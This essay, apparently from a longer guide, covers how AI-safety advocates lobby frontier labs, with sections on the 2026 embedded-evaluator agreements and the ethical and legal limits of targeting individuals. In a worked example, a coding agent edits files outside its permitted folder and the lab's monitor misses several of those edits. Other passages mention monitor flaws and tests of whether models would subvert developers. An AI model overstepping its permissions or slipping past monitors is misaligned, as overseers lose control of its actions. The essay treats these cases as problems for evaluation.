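*Why Do Corporations Engage in LGBT Rights Activism* (2020) covers the 500 largest listed American companies from 2011 to 2017. It concludes that LGBT employee groups persuaded management to take public positions, at least where the workforce was highly educated, as it is at AI laboratories. But if these groups form mainly under sympathetic bosses, a boss who was always going to speak out could explain both the group and the public statement.

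But a sympathetic chief executive may not be enough to commit a company to a public position. King and his colleagues later studied which companies signed public letters on social issues, taking account of industry, size and earlier social commitments. Kellogg Insight reports that neither the chief executive's politics, nor the top management team's, nor the employees' predicted signing on its own. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because employees may find it safer to organise under a friendly boss even if the boss alone can't commit the company.

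Selection is easy to see among the laboratories. Anthropic had the most signers of the July 2026 letter, and its chief executive signed too. Safety groups tend to approach companies where someone will answer. If they succeed more often at Anthropic, they may have been persuasive, or the company may already have been inclined to agree. In either case, they would learn little about their chances at xAI.

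The bias can also make influence look weaker than it is. Kalla and Broockman point out that donors might give most to politicians who are unlikely to support them. Donations could then be effective even if the data showed little connection between donations and votes. The German activists concentrated on two of the most powerful companies rather than the most pliable, and some AI campaigners choose the company they consider most reckless. Their methods might work well on easier targets, despite their low success rate against these companies.

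Advocates could take steps to better judge their own influence. Before approaching anyone, they could list every request they might reasonably make, record how likely they think each laboratory is to act without prompting, and choose at random which requests to pursue first. They could then compare their successes with how often laboratories made the other changes without being asked.

Even this comparison needs more cases than one organisation will ever have. If laboratories adopted 5% of such measures unprompted and 13% when asked, a study would need about 200 measures of each kind, requested and unrequested, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Several organisations could pool their records, but they would have to include the failures. In the meantime, they could test smaller, more frequent outcomes, such as whether decision-makers reply more often to a two-page memo than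 to a ten-page one.

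## Practitioners' accounts: fitting the request to the person

People who have worked in or around the laboratories give advocates more direct advice on how to word a request to one person there than experiments on legislators and voters, which help little with this. They mostly write from experience, without data, so their accounts are better for finding options than for choosing between them.

### The 15 levers

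In 2025 an AI safety advocate listed 15 "levers", in four groups, that act directly on frontier AI companies or the people in them.

| Group | Levers | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work | Join the company; build something it can use; collaborate with it | Employees, researchers, engineers |
| Governance | Regulate it; sue it; set standards for it | Legislators, people it has harmed, standards bodies |
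| Improving decisions | Convince its staff; spread ideas among them; set social expectations | Researchers, advisers, respected public figures |
| Economic | Invest in it; sell to it; buy from it; shape its market; influence whom it can hire; insure it | Investors, suppliers, customers, rivals, job candidates, insurers |

The advocate had thought about the list for one day and warned that it probably has gaps, especially under governance. The list doesn't rank the levers by effectiveness, so it gives no basis for choosing between a lawsuit and a research tool. It also leaves out indirect routes such as changing public opinion.

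The list is most useful for spotting people missing from a stakeholder map. Insurers, for example, could demand a safety certificate before selling directors the liability insurance they need. They have less reason to care about the very worst disasters, because no one would survive to make a claim.

Most of these levers belong to someone richer or more powerful than a typical advocate. A small nonprofit can build a tool, collaborate or try to convince someone, but it can't withhold chips. It would have to persuade a supplier to do that, and the supplier may have different goals. The list's example of an investor's leverage is SoftBank, which made an investment in OpenAI conditional on a change to its governance. That condition pushed OpenAI towards the restructuring that many safety advocates opposed.

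### Candidates who hold job offers

An anonymous employee of one laboratory argues that a company cares far more about someone's opinion after offering them a job than it did when they were posting online. The employee suggests using the follow-up call to raise concerns politely and to say which changes would make the offer easy to accept, such as a properly staffed alignment team, a public safety plan or better information security.

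A candidate who declines should tell the recruiter why, because the recruiter then has to explain the loss to a manager. A candidate who accepts can publicly praise the practice that attracted them. The employee has seen candidates win concessions and has heard recruiters talk about the effect on strategy, but gives no cases that anyone could check.

Anthropic's chief executive describes the same channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in that practice once a few candidates have done this.

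He is hardly neutral, since the habit also advertises Anthropic, and he sees his rivals' reactions only from outside. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. But I expect the channel to work sometimes, because a company that keeps losing researchers for the same reason has an obvious motive to deal with it.

Job candidates lose most of their leverage when they sign, so it makes sense for them to ask the recruiter for something they can check first, such as the text of the whistleblower policy or written permission to publish unfavourable results, rather than asking them to redesign the board, which a recruiter can't do.

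Once inside, the same person may have very little influence. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay from Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical company where ten employees worry seriously about misaligned AI and everyone else pays lip service. The ten have little political capital and keep their jobs by being easier to leave alone than to fire. Their safety measures have to use few resources and not interfere with anyone else's work. One commenter objected that almost nothing useful meets the second condition.

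The company is imaginary, but an advocate should consider whether a contact is in a similar position. If so, asking them to oppose a launch could use up all the goodwill they have. It would be better to bring them a finished tool they can install in an afternoon.

### A procedure for one request

Suppose a laboratory plans to release a coding agent on 15 March. Outside testers gave a trial version 200 tasks. In 12 of them, the agent edited files outside the folder it had permission to use, and the laboratory's monitor missed 5 of those 12. The testers want three weeks of outside testing of the monitor before the launch.

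1. **Name one decision and its date.** Three weeks of testing would have to start by 22 February. Anthropic took 33 days in autumn 2026 to get from a public pledge to letting evaluators in, and at that speed the request has to arrive by about 20 January. A less willing company would need longer.
2. **Find who can make it.** The product head sets the launch date here, but the security team controls access to the monitor. The testers need both to agree.
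3. **Find what evidence they accept.** OpenAI, in its guidance on outside evaluations, asks for reports that specify which claim a test was designed to address. It also points out that an agent's results depend partly on the tools and software around it, so a report that omits these will be easy to dismiss.
4. **Choose a messenger they trust.** This may be someone who cares less about the issue than the advocate does. A customer's head of security could get a faster answer from the product head than a safety campaigner would.
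5. **Make a request within their power.** If the person can only pass the request on, the advocate should ask for exactly that and supply a page they can forward.
6. **Decide beforehand what would count as success.** Here it would be a signed testing agreement by 22 February. A friendly meeting wouldn't count, and neither would a promise to "look into" the monitor.

The last step is the easiest to skip. An advocate who skips it and gets a warm reply but no test will be tempted to call the campaign a partial success.

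### One request, four people

The experiments on tailoring gave no reason to use more than one fact about a person, so the testers might adapt their request only to each person's responsibilities, as follows.

| Person | What they can grant | The request | Possible messenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | A repeat of the test and a place for it in the launch assessment | "Could you rerun these 12 tasks on the launch version and report what the monitor misses?" | The person who ran the tests |
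| Product head | Time in the launch schedule | "Could outside testers have three weeks before 15 March, or could file editing stay off until they finish?" | A large customer's head of security |
| Board committee member | A formal question to managers | "Could the committee ask for the monitor's miss rate, and who accepted it, before the launch?" | A former director or an academic the member knows |
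| Investor | A question to the chief executive | "Could you ask who answers for this monitor and whether anyone outside has tested it?" | Another investor |

The safety researcher needs the full logs and will notice that 12 cases are very few. With so few, the monitor's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. The product head probably doesn't need that range, but does need to know that the estimate is rough. For the committee member, the main point may be that nobody has formally accepted the risk. The investor will want to know what an incident could cost.

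All four should get the same unwelcome facts: the tests damaged no real system, and the launch version may behave differently from the trial version. An advocate who mentions these to the researcher but not to the investor will look dishonest as soon as one of them forwards an email. The safest approach is to attach the same one-page summary to every version of the request and change only the covering note.

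The definition of success also changes with the person asked. The researcher can't deliver a three-week delay, so a rerun whose results reach the people approving the launch would count. For the investor, success might be a written answer that names someone. Neither result would show that the monitor works, and the testers would still need an agreement with the product and security teams to find out.

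### Embedded evaluators: the pledges

Two chief executives publicly agreed to the request for the embedded evaluators of autumn 2026, and their companies then carried it out differently.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already described outside assessments as a protection against blind spots. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a pilot. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had them accompanied on site and issued them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The two groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

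In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

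### What the two companies delivered

Negotiating the terms was harder than getting the pledges. In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets. METR then published its own requests, which included private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. A day later Anthropic announced an agreement with METR.

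Under that agreement, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company made the arrangement because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work.

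"Embedded evaluators" can have very different rights, even within one company. At Anthropic, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where it reviews one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed its agreements with its four assessors on 16 November.

| Term | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and its four assessors, November 2026 |
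|---|---|---|
| Length | Amodei had promised "ongoing" access | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Set questions, such as whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with others |
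| Internal messages | Access to internal systems, with listed exceptions | No access to Slack |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can publish, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The entry on Anthropic's staff comes from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

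Critics thought OpenAI had delivered much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed really allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed safety researchers, called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise". Both comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story.

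Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but its work focuses on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company for statements confirming what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors get deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

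That is a reasonable defence of the assessments, but not of the claim that OpenAI matched Anthropic. Six people from Apollo working for four months is much more than two researchers working for three weeks, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but this still isn't employee-like access in any ordinary sense. However, OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Altman's pledge, as reported, had no deadline, so the company could delay indefinitely without clearly breaking it.

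Anthropic's version has limits too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and could spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His firm sells security services, so he may favour more auditing, but banks do have much larger teams of resident examiners.

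### Wording that outsiders can check

An advocate could have turned "employee-like access" into several promises that a company would visibly keep or break. The numbers here are only examples.

| Promise | Version an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Employee-like access | Evaluators can read the messages and documents available to the risk assessment team, except in published categories |
| Ongoing | Access lasts at least 12 months from 1 December, and the company gives 60 days' public notice before ending it |
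| Independent | Evaluators hold no shares in the company and publish their sources of funding |
| Able to talk to staff | Evaluators can privately interview any employee who agrees |
| Free to publish | The company has 30 days to request redactions, and evaluators can publish the number and category of those it requires |

OpenAI's November terms would fail at least the first, second and fourth tests, however "employee" is defined. Anthropic's would do better, although its announcement would need a minimum length to pass the second test.

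Asking for precise wording can delay or prevent an agreement. Altman accepted the general idea the day Amodei published it, but he might have refused or waited for his lawyers if the request had come with five conditions. His vague pledge was still valuable because critics could compare the November agreements with it. An advocate might therefore accept a vague promise when a leader offers one, then ask for detailed terms within days, while people are still paying attention.

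The second request should also go to different people. Altman could make the promise alone, but others had to settle the terms on access, confidentiality and interviews. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. If his account is right, nobody had instructed the staff negotiating with the auditors to carry out the pledge. A written note from Altman to those staff would have been a sensible request in September.

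Access doesn't help much if the company has made no clear claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. She wants the evidence made public so that people can develop safety standards without relying on opaque judgment. Apollo's assessment partly meets this concern because it covers four stated claims, including that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. An advocate could ask for the evidence behind each claim as well as Apollo's verdict on it.

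Amodei now wants embedded evaluators to be part of federal law. A statute could define the evaluators' access and apply the same terms to every company, which would make it harder for one of them to choose a weaker version.

### Cooperation and outside pressure

Practitioners disagree about whether to work with laboratories or press them from outside. The main arguments for cooperation are that outsiders need access to find specific problems and that staff are more willing to explain things to someone they trust. For example, after the summer pilot, OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that METR and Redwood had found in its production safeguards, although the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

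Companies also have some reason to be careful about whom they let in. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. A laboratory's security team could reasonably cite those incidents to argue for company-owned laptops, but the incidents are a poor argument against letting evaluators interview staff.

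The case against cooperation is that evaluators may become dependent on the company they assess. The company chooses them and can decline to renew the agreement, so an evaluator who wants to return has a reason to soften criticism. According to the 15 levers, a company can also use a collaboration to look safer than it is. This could happen even if everything the evaluator publishes is true, because the company's announcement will reach more people than the evaluator's section on limitations.

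Some protections are fairly simple. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should make it easier for METR to walk away from a bad agreement. An evaluator's right to say publicly what the company refused to show is probably more valuable than access to a few more documents.

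Outsiders who pressure a company without having access to it may demand the wrong thing, or something the company has already done, and staff may become less willing to talk to them. But pressure can also help people inside. After a bad news story about the company, managers may finally listen to an employee who has spent a year asking for outside testing.

The history of embedded evaluation supports a mixture of the two. In an earlier online discussion, an Anthropic employee doubted that any outside organisation could yet do a proper audit. Someone from METR replied that the laboratories' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. METR's funding and experience have grown since then, so capacity may have mattered too. But the Hugging Face attack had increased the pressure on every laboratory, and Anthropic went from a pledge to an agreement in about five weeks.

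In the October negotiations, METR also kept talking to Anthropic while publishing the terms it wanted. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The Reuters story on publication rights may have helped, or the two sides may have been close to agreeing anyway. METR could risk publishing its demands partly because Anthropic wanted METR's name on the assessment.

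OpenAI was under more direct pressure in November, when California sued it. It had been negotiating with outside auditors before the lawsuit, so ITPro may have overstated the case when it concluded that political pressure had forced the company's decision on evaluators. The pressure also didn't get OpenAI to offer Anthropic's terms, even though they had been public for a month.

One organisation can do some of both. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI criticised the scope of METR's work at OpenAI as extremely narrow, but he also called the four agreements reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones. Such criticism gives OpenAI staff who want wider access something to quote internally. An evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement would find it harder to campaign, since readers might wonder whether it was using confidential information. It would probably do better to publish its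 terms and findings and leave campaigning to groups without access.

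## Ethical, legal and practical limits of targeting individuals

An advocate who learns enough about someone to write them a good memo may also know enough to trick or frighten them. Ethics and law both limit how the advocate can use that knowledge. Ignoring either can end the advocate's access to a laboratory, and sometimes an employee's career.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision. They define persuasion narrowly, as offering reasons or incentives that the person can weigh and refuse, and coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option. Unlike a coerced person, a manipulated person doesn't know what is happening, often because the manipulator has exploited an assumption that is normally safe to make.

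A manipulator doesn't have to lie. In one example, friends who want to stop a person from spending the evening drinking post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where that person will see them. The friends have manipulated the person, even though the facts were true and the resulting decision was better. An advocate would do the same by getting three acquaintances to share an article just before a launch so that an executive thinks concern is spreading by itself. Emailing the executive the same article with a covering note would be persuasion.

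Some philosophers think manipulation can also be open, as in a blatant guilt trip. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define, and asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues reply that people understand roughly why the warnings are there, but that the influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to introduce them. This standard is practical for advocates too. An executive doesn't need to know how many drafts a memo went through, but should correctly understand who is asking and why.

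**Choosing evidence for a reader.** An advocate can omit evidence that matters less to a particular reader, but not evidence that would probably change the reader's mind. In the earlier example, testers found that a laboratory's monitor missed 5 of 12 violations. They can send the product head this figure without the full logs, since everyone expects an advocate to select evidence. But the product head would assume that the testers hadn't run a second round in which the monitor caught everything. If they had and left it out, the memo would be manipulative even if every sentence in it were true.

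The common advice to find a trusted messenger makes it easy to accidentally hide who is behind a message. Suppose a bank's head of security asks a lab's product head for three more weeks of testing because a safety group suggested it. She may sincerely agree with the group, but the product head will probably assume that the bank thought of it and that a contract depends on the answer. She could prevent this by saying that a safety group raised the issue and the bank agrees. If the real source is an employee who fears dismissal, she can say she is passing on a concern from someone she can't name, so that the product head at least knows to allow for an unknown interest.

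**Exploiting a personal weakness.** In another of their examples, someone wins an argument by subtly reminding a partner of something unrelated that the partner feels guilty about. An advocate might similarly learn that a safety researcher blames herself for an old incident and keep alluding to it before a launch. If the incident is relevant, the advocate can ask directly what has changed since then, but otherwise should not bring it up.

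The definition of manipulation doesn't cover everything an advocate should avoid. Openly using someone's bereavement to press for a delay wouldn't meet it, but would still be cruel.

Manipulation is unlikely to be justified in ordinary lobbying of a laboratory, even if the advocate believes AI could kill everyone. Susser and colleagues accept that it might be justified to save a kidnapping victim, though they say it remains a harm to be weighed against the benefit. But the police in that case know there is a victim, while an advocate can rarely be so sure that a particular delay will reduce the danger. The advocate may also need the same executive's trust next year, and manipulation that is exposed could damage other groups' access as well.

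### Could the advocate show the person their entry?

If the problem with manipulation is that it is hidden, an advocate can test for it by asking whether they could show each person their own row of the map. The head of product in the first example might dispute that they want a launch by summer, or that they listen to the head of security, but would have little reason to feel tricked. They would have more reason to feel tricked if the row included the note "praise their legacy before asking."

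The test sometimes gives the wrong answer. An honest entry such as "little real influence" would be embarrassing to show but not manipulative, and showing an entry might expose a former employee who supplied it. The test also misses threats, which work only if the target knows about them. It is more useful to ask whether a plan would still work if the person had read it, and whether they could then safely refuse. A good argument for outside testing would pass both parts. A staged coincidence would fail the first part, and a threat would fail the second.

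The advocate may also be unable to keep the map private. European law gives people a right to see data about themselves, lawyers can demand documents in a lawsuit, and files can leak.

### Privacy and data protection

A stakeholder map should include a decision-maker's job and public statements about AI because they help explain how that person may use their authority. It should leave out health, religion, relationships and home life, even if the details are easy to find. A private fact can occasionally look relevant, for instance if a director's partner works for a rival. An advocate can then ask the company how it handles conflicts of interest, without investigating the couple.

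When an advocate approaches a decision-maker through a trusted friend or relative, the decision-maker may not realise that a casual conversation is part of a campaign, and the friend or relative may find it hard to refuse. Some relatives also have an official role. Daniela Amodei is Dario Amodei's sister, but she is also Anthropic's president and board chair, so writing to her about board business is ordinary. Asking her to raise the matter at a family dinner would be different. Many laboratory staff and safety advocates are friends, so a complete ban on talking about work would be unrealistic. A friend can choose to forward a memo that says who wrote it, but the advocate shouldn't ask the friend to report what the executive says in private.

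Private details can also mislead the people who collect them. In 2025, OpenAI suspected a link between Elon Musk and the chair of CANI, a small group that opposed its restructuring, because the chair lived in a house owned by a company with "Tesla" in its name, according to The Decoder. The owners, an elderly couple, said the name came from an old street name.

In Europe, keeping this kind of stakeholder map can break the law. In July 2021 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the agricultural company Monsanto €400,000 over a very similar file, which the public relations firm Fleishman-Hillard had compiled during the debate over the weedkiller glyphosate. The file covered more than 200 people, including politicians, journalists and scientists. Bloomberg's *Monsanto Fined For Illegally Keeping Tabs on Politicians, Media* reports that it ranked them by credibility and ability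 to influence public debate. Seven of them complained after the press revealed the file in 2019, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines.

The CNIL said that compiling such lists wasn't illegal in itself, but that they should include only people who could "reasonably expect" to appear because of their work or public standing, IBTimes reported. Monsanto's main failing was that nobody told the people on the list that they were on it. *CNIL refuses to let Monsanto off the hook*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the regulator's approach to this duty to inform as strict.

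By that reasoning, a laboratory's chief executive can expect to appear on an advocate's map, a junior researcher has much less reason to expect it, and the chief executive's friends have none. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU law behind the fine, normally requires an organisation to notify people within a month if it has obtained their data from elsewhere. Exceptions include cases where notifying them would take disproportionate effort, and special rules apply to journalism and academic research. People can also object to the use of their data. Political and philosophical beliefs get extra protection, so a column for someone's "likely position" needs care if it goes beyond what they have said publicly.

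An advocacy group based in the EU has to follow these rules even if everyone on its map lives in California. Britain has similar rules, which apply to a London group studying Google DeepMind. California's main privacy statute applies to businesses, so it doesn't cover most nonprofits. European regulators may also act against small organisations. The CNIL (2026) lists a €2,000 fine that January for an election candidate who failed to respect people's rights to information and access.

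### Protest and intimidation

Privacy matters more when some people are willing to attack the people named on a stakeholder map. Most of the protests reported outside the laboratories in 2025 and 2026 were marches and hunger strikes. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had helped found the group Stop AI, began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started his own outside Google DeepMind's London office. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that the strikes got press coverage but no response from either company.

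Trazzi then organised marches. Nearly 200 people took part in March 2026, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*, and about 400 went to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. The July march's one official demand, quoted in Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), was that each chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same.

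In November, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic to protest against using AI to improve AI. He was on his tenth day on 2 December (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*). Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days (Tom's Hardware, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*).

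A hunger strike isn't manipulation in the sense Susser and colleagues use, because the pressure is open. It would be coercion if the company had no acceptable way to refuse. Anthropic evidently could tolerate the publicity in 2025. But as a striker's health worsens, individual employees may feel they have no acceptable choice, even if the company's managers think they do.

Threats and violence are plainly different from lawful persuasion. Police said a man threatened OpenAI's San Francisco office in November 2025, prompting a temporary lockdown, according to HNGN's *Man Charged With Attempted Arson and Murder After Throwing Incendiary Device* (2026). On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary device. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with two counts of attempted murder and accused him of later threatening people at OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The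 US Justice Department said he was carrying a document that called for crimes against AI executives and investors, according to Henrys, in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*. These are still allegations, and the latest court report is from July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

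The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, two groups that campaign on AI risk, condemned the attack. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that the suspect had been active on a PauseAI forum two years earlier, but that it was unclear what led him to violence. His presence on the forum doesn't show that PauseAI encouraged the attack. The group doesn't allow even non-violent direct action, which is partly why Reichstadter and others wanted a separate organisation.

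Lawful protest may embarrass or annoy a company's leaders, but they can still disagree safely, while intimidation makes them afraid for themselves or their families. Blocking an entrance may be illegal without being a threat. Demonstrating outside someone's home, even legally, is much closer to intimidation than demonstrating the same way at an office, because it involves relatives who have no part in the decision.

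Ordinary advocates can also frighten people without meaning to. After an attack, a security team might reasonably worry about someone who keeps messaging an executive's personal phone. Advocates should use work channels and stop when asked. A stakeholder map should never include home addresses, travel habits or details about children, since advocates don't need this information and it could help someone plan violence.

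### Quiet influence and the public

Even a polite, honest approach raises a question of legitimacy. A researcher who knows a laboratory's director may affect a technology that billions of people will use, though neither was elected. Advocates with such access often share friends, funders or former employers with the people they lobby, so they may overlook the concerns of people outside that group. Their success can also keep an issue off the public agenda. If a laboratory agrees to a voluntary test, for example, legislators may see less need for a mandatory one.

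The companies already make these decisions without asking the public. Reichstadter told Futurism that none of them has a right to knowingly endanger his life and his family's. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said that OpenAI had built up its assets for the explicit charitable purpose of benefiting humanity (NBC News, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). If so, outsiders have a better claim to be heard there than at an ordinary company. Commercial interests won't limit their own influence out of respect for the public. By 2025, tech investors and AI firms had raised more than $100 million for Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many proposed AI rules, according to The Decoder.

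The companies' behaviour is a good reason to give more people a say, but it doesn't entitle a few advocates to speak for everyone. Public protest has the advantage of being open to anyone, but 400 marchers in San Francisco don't represent the public either.

The legitimacy of lobbying a laboratory depends partly on what the advocate asks for. Asking it to publish test results, admit an independent evaluator or support a law gives other people more chance to judge its decisions. Privately asking it to decide which political values its models should promote gives them less. A request to delay a dangerous launch falls in between because it keeps options open but may deprive users of something valuable. Advocates can make their requests more legitimate by publishing them and disclosing their own funding sources, unless doing so would expose an employee.

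### Confidentiality and trade secrets

The legal limits below are mainly those of US law, and someone facing a real case needs a lawyer.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An unreleased model's design would often qualify. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy counts as an improper way to obtain a secret, so an advocate who asks for one can be liable as well as the employee who shares it.

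Confidentiality agreements usually cover more than trade secrets. An employee may have promised not to reveal which executive opposed a launch, even if that information has no commercial value. An advocate who knows about the promise and encourages the employee to break it could be sued for interfering with the contract.

Federal law protects an employee who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection doesn't cover giving the same document to an advocacy group.

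A company's accusation isn't proof that anyone took a secret. A federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026, then refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to investigate. She said xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. People involved in such a case can face years of legal costs even if the claim fails.

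### Inside information

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added the risk of insider trading. An unannounced delay to a major model could be "material" information, meaning that it could matter to a reasonable investor. If an employee reveals the delay in breach of a duty and for personal benefit, anyone who knows this and trades on the information can be liable. The benefit can be cash, but courts have also counted a gift of information to a friend or relative who trades.

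In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former officer of an insurance company told an analyst, Raymond Dirks, that the company was committing fraud. Dirks investigated and told clients, some of whom sold their shares. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour because the insiders had wanted to expose the fraud, not to profit from it. The ruling is somewhat reassuring for people who report wrongdoing, but it would be unwise to treat it as permission to share launch plans.

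An advocate who receives unpublished information about a laboratory shouldn't trade on it or pass it to anyone who might, including donors, who may own shares in AI companies. Information about Google DeepMind or xAI could move the shares of their listed parent companies, and news about OpenAI could move those of partners such as Microsoft.

### Competition law and joint slowdowns

Many proposals for slowing AI depend on rival laboratories acting together, which can conflict with competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several companies agree to delay their products, customers have fewer to choose from, whatever the reason for the delay.

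An agreement among AI laboratories to pause development may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The argument for pausing because racing is dangerous seems similar.

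The comparison isn't exact, because courts tend to be more lenient towards joint technical standards than towards agreements on price, and laboratories could argue that a common safety test improves their products. But no court appears to have ruled on a joint pause in AI development, so an executive's lawyers may advise against one even if it would be legal.

The form of a request affects its legal risk. Trazzi demanded a conditional public promise, which is meant to let each company reassure its rivals, but a lawyer could see it as an invitation to form an agreement. Asking one company to act on its own is usually safer. Companies can also jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all, since US law generally protects joint lobbying even for measures that would reduce competition. The July 2026 staff letter, which was addressed to the US government, roughly followed this approach.

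Advocates who talk to several laboratories have to be careful about passing information between them. If one research head says "we'll wait if they will" and an advocate tells a rival, the advocate may have helped form an agreement between the two companies. It would be better to publish a proposal, let each company respond separately, and involve competition lawyers before holding a joint meeting.

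### Whom California's whistleblower protection covers

SB 53 protects far fewer laboratory employees from retaliation than its reputation suggests. It covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

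They also have to tell the right people. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a covered role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A few invented cases show how narrow this is:

| Who reports, and to whom | Does SB 53 protect them? |
|---|---|
| A biosecurity tester tells the attorney general about a catastrophic risk | Yes, with reasonable cause |
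| The same tester sends the evidence to an advocacy group | No |
| A designer with no safety duties tells the attorney general | Probably not |
| An outside evaluator who isn't an employee tells the attorney general | No |

The designer may have other protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to the government or to someone with authority over them. It helps less with conduct that is dangerous but legal. Separate federal rules protect staff at listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, which could apply if a company misled investors about safety.

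Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the employee who makes a report monthly updates. An advocate can safely tell staff that these routes exist, but shouldn't tell a particular employee that a disclosure is protected. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an employee who trades proposal drafts with outsiders, as one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 did.

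### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies also investigate advocates. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. The recipients said these legal demands for documents or testimony were overly broad and looked like intimidation.

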